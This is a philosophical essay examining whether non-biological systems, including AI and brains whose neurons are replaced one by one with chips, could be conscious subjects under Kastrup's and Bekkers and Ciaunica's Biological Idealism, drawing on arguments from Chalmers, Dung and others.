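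A thing's history can still be evidence of whether it is a subject, as when engineers have built a machine to imitate an animal. But we check where a banknote came from because its origin is part of what makes it genuine or forged. Nobody has shown that origin is also part of what makes something a subject. Being a subject may be more like being magnetic, which doesn't depend on where a piece of iron came from.

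### Is it true by definition?

Kastrup writes that if anyone creates an artificial consciousness, "the result will again be biology". Bekkers and Ciaunica would call a self-producing silicon system a new form of life. The claim that there can be no non-biological alter may therefore be true only by definition, because they would call any successful candidate biological.

The suspicion is only partly fair. A chemist can test whether a system produces the parts that carry out its own production without asking whether it feels anything. As long as Bekkers and Ciaunica use "alive" to mean passing that test, the claim that every subject is alive could be false, because a subject might fail the test. They can then call the silicon system alive without making the claim empty. It would become empty if they decided whether something is self-producing by whether they think it is a subject. Their treatment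 of xenobots and their definition of consciousness as self-maintenance both come close to this.

Kastrup's claim could also be false if by "biology" he means ATP, DNA and the other processes he lists. But if he would broaden the word to cover whatever an artificial alter looked like, his prediction that it will be biology couldn't fail. The mirror bacterium shows that he will probably have to broaden it a little, and he doesn't say how much further he would broaden it.

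Much of the confusion comes from the word "non-biological", which can mean that people made a thing, that its chemistry is unfamiliar, or that it doesn't produce itself. Once Bekkers and Ciaunica drop the history condition, they should accept that a subject could be non-biological in the first two senses. Kastrup accepts the first and seems to doubt the second. Biological Idealism is then left with the claim that nothing could have private experiences without producing itself. This claim is substantive but narrower than the slogan that only living things are conscious, since it would allow for a conscious, self-producing factory on the moon.

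Creating life with a different chemistry would provide some evidence about which feature of life matters for consciousness, because known organisms have too many features in common for us to tell. If a silicon system unrelated to them produced itself, looked for what it needed and nursed its injuries, that would be some reason to think that self-production matters more than cells, ATP or ancestry. But self-production and apparent experience would still be occurring together, so we wouldn't know whether something that didn't produce itself could also be a subject.

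## Silicon: computers running AI and brains replaced neuron by neuron

If every subject must produce itself, the computers that run AI today aren't subjects, because they don't produce themselves. But the argument from entropy doesn't establish that condition. Bekkers and Ciaunica offer idealists several other grounds for excluding computers. They call their criterion "substrate-neutral" and say that AI happens not to meet it at present, yet they also conclude that any foreseeable AI technology "cannot be conscious". To support the stronger claim, they need arguments that apply to more than today's machines.

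### Simulated kidneys and simulated storms

Kastrup says he could simulate a kidney on his iMac, accurately down to the molecules, and that no sane person would expect the iMac to urinate on his desk. He thinks it is just as odd to expect consciousness from a simulation of the brain's information flow. Bekkers and Ciaunica make the same point with an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a program predicts every raindrop in a storm without anything getting wet.

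Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reply in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that whether a simulation reproduces the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A simulated calculator really does add, whereas a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. A simulation copies a thing's abstract pattern but not its material, so it reproduces only things for which the pattern is enough. The kidney argument therefore works only if consciousness, like urine, requires a particular material, which is what the two sides disagree about.

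Kastrup can answer that, for an idealist, the question is whether a computer could separate part of consciousness from the rest, not whether it could produce consciousness. A program that calculates what a separate mind would do needn't separate anything. However, the computer running the program is a real object with physical effects. The kidney simulation produces no urine, but running it heats the iMac. So the argument shows that simulating a subject is not enough to create one, but it leaves open whether the computer is a subject for some other reason.

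A reader commented under Kastrup's article that a dialysis machine does a kidney's work without any living cells. It can do this because real blood flows through it. The kidney example therefore counts against descriptions of kidneys, not against artificial kidneys.

Most AI systems aren't simulations of a brain. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, and nobody designed it to track what neurons do. The simulation argument is a good reply to someone who expects the model to be conscious because it copies a brain, but it doesn't apply to other reasons for expecting consciousness.

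Bekkers and Ciaunica add that an AI is "transparent", because engineers can inspect all of its code, whereas a true subject is "opaque" and has a private inner life. This confuses having a hidden mechanism with having private experiences. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and most of the connections between them, but if the worm has experiences, the map doesn't give anyone else those experiences. An idealist should likewise expect that inspecting every transistor in a computer would show only how the machine looks from outside.

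### Where does the program end?

Bekkers and Ciaunica ask where an AI would be if it were a subject. The subject could be the chip, the data centre or a network spread over several continents, and it might include the power station. They also ask whether it dies each time it finishes a calculation. They think any answer would be arbitrary, whereas an organism draws its own boundary.

People who take AI consciousness seriously agree that it is hard to say what the conscious subject would be. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers has recently distinguished several things you might be talking to when you talk to a chatbot: the model, the hardware running it, a "thread" tied to one conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. One widely used model might therefore correspond to a single subject or to a separate subject for each open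 conversation.

But a boundary can exist even if we don't know where it lies. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks growing from one root system. Kastrup thinks plants are alters, so he has to decide whether Pando is one alter or thousands, and he can't do that by looking at its metabolism. Even so, he wouldn't conclude that the grove contains no alters.

Kastrup's model of a boundary, with its dots and missing arrows, also fits some software well. A company can run many conversations on one chip at the same time, and nothing in one can bring up anything in another. He would reply that the words in a conversation aren't mental contents just because we can read them. That is reasonable, but it means he objects to software because he doubts it has any experience of the right kind to be separated, not because it lacks separation.

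The problem also depends on how companies currently run AI. If a robot carried its own chips and batteries, had touch sensors over its whole surface and exchanged no data with anything else, it would be about as easy to say where the robot ends as where a crab ends. Bekkers and Ciaunica would object that engineers drew this boundary and that the robot doesn't maintain it, but this objection repeats the requirement of autopoiesis without adding another argument from uncertainty.

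Another objection is to the view that consciousness depends on information processing. An avalanche also takes in quantities such as mass and friction and settles into a stable state, so people who hold this view must explain why it isn't a mind. A functionalist can answer that minds store what they learn, compare it with what they perceive and use the result to choose what to do, while avalanches do none of this. There may be borderline cases, but they don't make the distinction arbitrary.

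### Electricity and training

Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that a data centre doesn't metabolise, even though it takes in a great deal of energy and gives off heat. A cell uses much of its energy to rebuild itself, while a data centre uses its electricity to switch transistors and keep them cool. When a chip fails, a technician replaces it with one made in a factory elsewhere.

They say that the hardware has no inherent interest in the program's survival. That is true, but the phosphate in your cells has no interest in your survival either. If an organism has such an interest, it comes from how its parts work together, so the computer can't be ruled out just because its parts have no such interest.

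A similar objection is that a model could be said to grow during training, when engineers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well on some measure. Bekkers and Ciaunica answer by pointing to another real difference, which is that training changes the weights on chips that already exist, whereas an embryo builds its own body.

They then draw a more doubtful conclusion about goals. They say an organism's drive to survive is intrinsic, while an AI's goals are imposed on it. They count even goals that emerged during training and that nobody chose as imposed, because these still come from the system's training and architecture. But hunger comes from natural selection, which acted on our ancestors before we existed. If a goal is imposed whenever it comes from outside the individual, then hunger is imposed too. They could reply that hunger serves the body that has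 it, which is a better answer, but it again depends on the body maintaining itself.

Even if a data centre made its own chips, a program running in it might not count as conscious by their criterion, because the candidate subject would be the whole self-producing facility. The program would be more like a clinical alter, which depends on a body it doesn't produce. Whether the program was also a subject would be a separate question.

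The arguments exclude quite different sets of machines:

| Argument | What it would exclude, if sound | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation isn't the real thing | Any computer whose only claim to be a subject is the program it runs | A computer that is a subject because of its physical organization |
| A program has no boundary of its own | AI spread over shared hardware | A self-contained robot |
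| Using energy isn't metabolism | Machines that others build and repair, including all present computers | A machine that rebuilds itself |
| Training isn't self-construction | Models trained on ready-made chips | A machine that grows its own hardware |

Only the simulation argument is about computing itself, and it assumes that consciousness doesn't depend on a pattern alone. The points about energy and training are true of present computers, but they matter only if a subject must build and maintain itself.

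### Functional descriptions under idealism

Chandaria and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that idealists should not ignore the debate about computation, even if it starts from physicalism. They separate the question of what consciousness is from the "mapping problem" of finding out which kinds of organization go with which kinds of experience. People who disagree about what consciousness is can work together on the mapping problem, provided they accept that organization and experience are linked in some way we could discover.

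They say that functional descriptions still apply if reality is mental. An idealist can agree that a brain stores memories and that a computer sorts a list, even if she thinks both are appearances of something mental. Information depends on whatever carries it, and it makes no difference here whether the carrier is matter or mind.

This seems right, but it doesn't show that a computer could be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels at which we can describe a system: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its workings as an organism, and its dealings with its environment. Theories of consciousness differ about which level matters most. An idealist who thinks the organism level matters most can accept all five descriptions of a laptop and still deny that the laptop is a subject, as long as she has a reason for choosing that level.

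They also built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in each level. For current language models, its results ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they set the confidence and read the evidence. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and isn't a measured range. A fly scored high because most of the evidence about flies is at the levels that concern organisms and their surroundings.

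Their treatment of idealism needs two changes before Kastrup could use it. First, they write that if idealism is true, rocks and computers are all conscious, which Kastrup denies. Second, they treat whether an AI has rich, varied experience as the useful question. Kastrup can accept that there is rich experience behind a computer, as behind a storm, without accepting that the computer is a separate subject. He needs to know what kind of organization goes with the boundary of a separate subject, and a theory of why some experiences are richer than others may not explain that.

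### Dung's psychological duplicates

In *Consciousness without biology*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that silicon "psychological duplicates" of people would be conscious. These machines would behave as people do in every possible situation and share the broad functional organization of a human mind. They would remember, pay attention and reason by the same steps, but have no cells. Dung also argues that the laws of nature allow such machines to exist. If he is right, even the claim that the laws of nature require conscious subjects to be alive is false.

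Dung first argues that ordinary people who had spent years with one of these machines, which can also have a human face and skin that feels human, would find its consciousness as obvious as their friends'. Our belief that our friends are conscious doesn't rest on scientific evidence, and Dung doubts that a clever theory should make us give up something so obvious.

This is the weaker of Dung's arguments. An impression can persist even when we know it is false, as when two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them. Bekkers and Ciaunica think that we have a biological drive to detect and protect life, and that a convincing machine would trigger it by mistake. They would have to show that this is a mistake, but Dung can't rule it out just by predicting how strongly people would feel.

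Dung's main argument is about what scientists would conclude if they had unlimited time and made no errors. They would start with rough measures of consciousness in people, such as whether someone reports seeing a flash. They would check these against other measures, drop the ones that don't fit, and look for a single underlying process that explains why the rest go together. Then they would extend the measures to animals and eventually to machines. In psychological duplicates, they would find the same learning, reasoning and reports as in people, and the simplest explanation would be one process common to both. He thinks they would identify this process with consciousness.

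Someone who thinks consciousness requires life could say that two different processes produce the same behaviour, but this account assumes more and explains less. Or she could accept that the process is the same and say that consciousness is something else that only living beings have. Dung replies that this abandons the method, which took consciousness to be whatever explains the measures.

Sugar and saccharin show how that reply could go wrong. Both make tea taste sweet, and the common explanation is that both act on the same receptors on the tongue, but it doesn't follow that saccharin is sugar. Chemists can tell the two apart by other tests, whereas a psychological duplicate would pass every test of behaviour that a person passes. So we might never be able to find out that a duplicate lacked experience, but that wouldn't show that it had experience.

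An idealist has a particular reason to resist here, because she starts with experience and explains the rest of the world in terms of it. She doesn't posit experience to explain what people do, so she need not treat the simplest explanation of behaviour as a guide to where experience is.

Dung also says in a footnote that his argument isn't meant to apply to theories held on grounds independent of empirical evidence, such as panpsychism. Kastrup could use this exception for idealism itself, but not for his claim that alters look like metabolizing organisms, since he bases that on observation. He relies on likeness to himself, and by that standard a psychological duplicate would be a much better candidate for a conscious subject than an amoeba. He discounts machines built to imitate people, but a machine whose inner workings also matched ours would be harder to discount.

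### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip. The chip receives the signals the neuron would have received and sends the signals it would have sent, at the same times, so the cells around it carry on as before. The surgeon repeats this until all of your roughly 86 billion neurons are chips. You talk and act exactly as you would have without the surgery. Are you still conscious?

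Bekkers and Ciaunica present an argument that a brain would stay conscious if chips replaced its neurons one by one. The first chip makes no difference, so the next one doesn't either, and so on to the last. In that form the argument is poor, because the same reasoning would prove that you can't get rid of a heap of sand by removing one grain at a time.

Chalmers gave a better argument in 1995 by considering what the middle of the process would be like. If your experience disappears by the end, it must either vanish all at once or fade. A law of nature that let a single chip switch off a whole mind would be very strange. Suppose instead that your experience fades. Halfway through, you look at a ripe tomato and have only a faint experience of its color. The chips have preserved everything your neurons did, so you still say that it is bright red, and by every functional test you believe it.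 You are awake, attentive and reasoning well, yet wrong about almost everything you are experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that your experience would not fade.

People can be badly wrong about their experience. In Anton syndrome, patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture and invent descriptions of what is in front of them, so their thinking is clearly impaired as well as their sight. In Chalmers's case, only the experience itself has gone wrong.

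Chalmers isn't a physicalist about consciousness, and he offers his conclusion as a law of nature, not a logical truth, so an idealist could accept it. Kastrup's model even seems to favour it, because the model depends only on which contents can evoke which others. If a neuron's activity helped a smell call up a memory, the activity of the chip that replaces it does the same, and every link is still in place. Kastrup could reply that the chip only influences the alter from outside, as light and sound do. But he would then need a way to distinguish influences across the alter's boundary from links within it. He can't simply say that links within it run through living cells, because the example is supposed to test that claim.

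### The prediction of depersonalization

Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that experience would fade, even though the person would behave normally throughout. They say that each chip that replaces a neuron cuts off a piece of the living stream of consciousness. They suggest that the person might notice this as growing depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies. Her thoughts would seem "mechanized" or "foreign", and in the end there would be only a "speaking automaton".

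It isn't clear that idealism implies this. They write that each piece is severed from universal consciousness, but under idealism nothing can be, since there is nothing else to be part of. Presumably they mean that the piece leaves the *subject*. But Kastrup thinks that when a body's metabolism falters, the boundary around an alter weakens and the self seems to widen. On his account, a person losing her living neurons might expect to feel more connected to the world rather than increasingly cut off from herself.

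The prediction also conflicts with their claim that a mental state is identical to the physical state that is its outward appearance. When chips have replaced half of the neurons, the other half fire exactly as they would have anyway, because the chips send them the same signals the original neurons would have sent. If those living neurons look the same, the experiences that appear as their activity should be the same too. The only physical difference is in the chips, which aren't supposed to be part of the subject. She could therefore lose some experiences, but it is hard to see how she could gain a new one, such as the feeling that her thoughts are foreign.

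Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that identity partly because they want feelings to have effects. A person who feels that her mind is slipping away would normally say so, but here she can't. If the feeling never affects what she says or does, it is as powerless as the "mental residue" they criticize Jaegwon Kim for leaving.

They mention that a neuron's function may be inseparable from its metabolism. If that is right, no chip could do exactly what a neuron does, and Chalmers's example would be impossible under the laws of nature. This would be a good reply to Chalmers, but it would also undermine their own prediction, because the patient's behaviour would change as the chips went in.

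Their account of the end of the process has another problem. The person's brain is now silicon, but her heart, skin and liver are alive, and her body still repairs itself. By their criterion, she still has an autopoietic boundary. Their definition of consciousness includes a patient under deep anaesthesia, so they should say that this person is conscious too, though perhaps without feeling anything. Kastrup thinks that an oak is an alter even though it has no brain, so he would have to explain why her living body is not one. The surgeon would have to replace much more than her neurons to produce an automaton with no subject.

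### What artificial limbs show

Nobody can test this on neurons, so Bekkers and Ciaunica turn to people who have lost a limb. They cite four findings as a "mild empirical analogue":

- Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, which is often painful and can last for decades.
- In a 2004 study of people who used artificial limbs successfully, all of them found the limb unnatural at first. One compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Some came to feel it as part of the body and others as a tool.
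- In 2008, researchers got people who had lost a hand to feel that a rubber hand was their own, but only by making them see touches on the rubber hand at the same time as they felt touches on their own skin.
- In a 2021 study, artificial arms worked better and produced more natural brain activity after surgeons had redirected the patients' severed nerves into other muscle and skin.

They conclude that replacing living parts affects experience, and that people accept an artificial part to the extent that living tissue connects them to it.

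But the chips in the thought experiment do everything the neurons did, whereas an artificial hand does only part of what a natural hand does. A human palm and its fingers have around 17,000 touch receptors, and most artificial hands send back little or no sensation. This lack of sensation is enough to explain why they feel foreign. The surgery equally supports this explanation and Bekkers and Ciaunica's, because redirecting the nerves restores some of the missing signals.

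Cochlear implants are a closer comparison, since they take over from cells that pass signals to the brain. Many people who lost their hearing as adults say that voices sound robotic at first. But an implant has at most about two dozen electrodes in place of some 3,500 sensory cells, and voices often come to sound more natural over the following months, even though the implant is still not alive.

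Phantom limbs are odd evidence for a tie between experience and living tissue, because the experience of a hand continues after the living hand is gone. This suggests that the experience depends more on brain activity than on the hand. Healthy people can also come to feel that a rubber hand, which has no living tissue, is theirs, often within a few minutes. Bekkers and Ciaunica stress that somebody has to bring this feeling about by matching sight and touch, but a person's own hand also provides matching sight and touch all day.

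Living limbs can also feel foreign. After some strokes, people insist that their own arm belongs to someone else. The arm metabolizes as it did before the stroke, but the brain processes it differently.

These cases also differ in how we know about them. People with artificial limbs tell researchers that the limb feels strange, but Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that someone with chips in her brain would feel strange and never say so. No study that relies on people describing how they feel could be a close parallel to the chip case.

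### Could anything refute the prediction?

Bekkers and Ciaunica want their theory to be open to refutation. They say that evidence against it would include a person whose behaviour and self-reports stayed the same after her whole brain was replaced with silicon.

But her report is part of her behaviour. If she says "I feel just the same as before", her mouth moves because the chips sent the same signals her neurons would have sent. Bekkers and Ciaunica expect her to say this, since they predict that behaviour will stay the same while experience fades. Chalmers expects the same words because he thinks they will be true. Both views predict her report with equal confidence, so it can't count against either.

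Suppose instead that she complains that her thoughts have become foreign. This change in her behaviour would strictly contradict Bekkers and Ciaunica, even though it would seem to support them. It would show that the chips weren't doing everything the neurons had done.

If you had the operation and were still having experiences at the end, you would know that the prediction was false in your case. You couldn't convince anyone else, since you would say the same thing if the prediction were true. If it were fully true, you would have no experiences by the end, so you couldn't find out that it was true.

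Bekkers and Ciaunica could make the prediction testable by giving up the claim that behaviour would stay the same. They would then claim that no chip can fully replace a living neuron, and that patients would notice and complain. If patients' reports stayed the same, that would be evidence against this version. But Bekkers and Ciaunica could no longer say that silicon can copy everything a brain does except experience. They could still hold that a chatbot is an unconscious mimic, because a system can learn to write about pain from text without having parts that work as neurons do.

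#### Replacing part of a brain and then reversing it

Replacing only part of a brain temporarily might seem better. Surgeons could disconnect the area that handles the left half of a woman's visual field, connect a chip in its place, keep the disconnected tissue healthy, and reconnect the tissue a month later. Most of her brain would be alive throughout, and she could compare the left side of her vision with the right, and the month with the chip to the months before and after. Schneider has proposed a similar test, in which people try out chips in parts of the brain and say whether anything is missing.

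If the chip is a perfect substitute, though, we learn no more from this than from full replacement. The living areas that compare left with right receive the same signals as before, so the woman will say that the two sides match. When the surgeons reconnect her own tissue, she will remember a normal month, because the chip sent her memory the same signals the tissue would have sent. Chalmers describes a version in which someone flips a switch back and forth between a piece of brain and its silicon copy. Even if the person's experience changed with every flip, she would never remark on it. He takes this as a reason to think that the experience wouldn't change, but it also means that reversing the operation couldn't show that it had.

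Partial replacement is more useful when the substitute is imperfect, as any real one would be. Researchers could compare patients who had a silicon implant with patients who had a graft of living neurons in the same place, matching the groups on tests of sight, reaction and memory. If experience depends on what the replacement does, both groups should report about equally often that something is missing. If it depends on living tissue, the silicon group might report this more often. A functionalist could reply, perhaps correctly, that the tests had missed something living neurons do. But if the silicon group reported it no more often than the graft group, that would count, at least modestly, against anyone who had predicted a difference.
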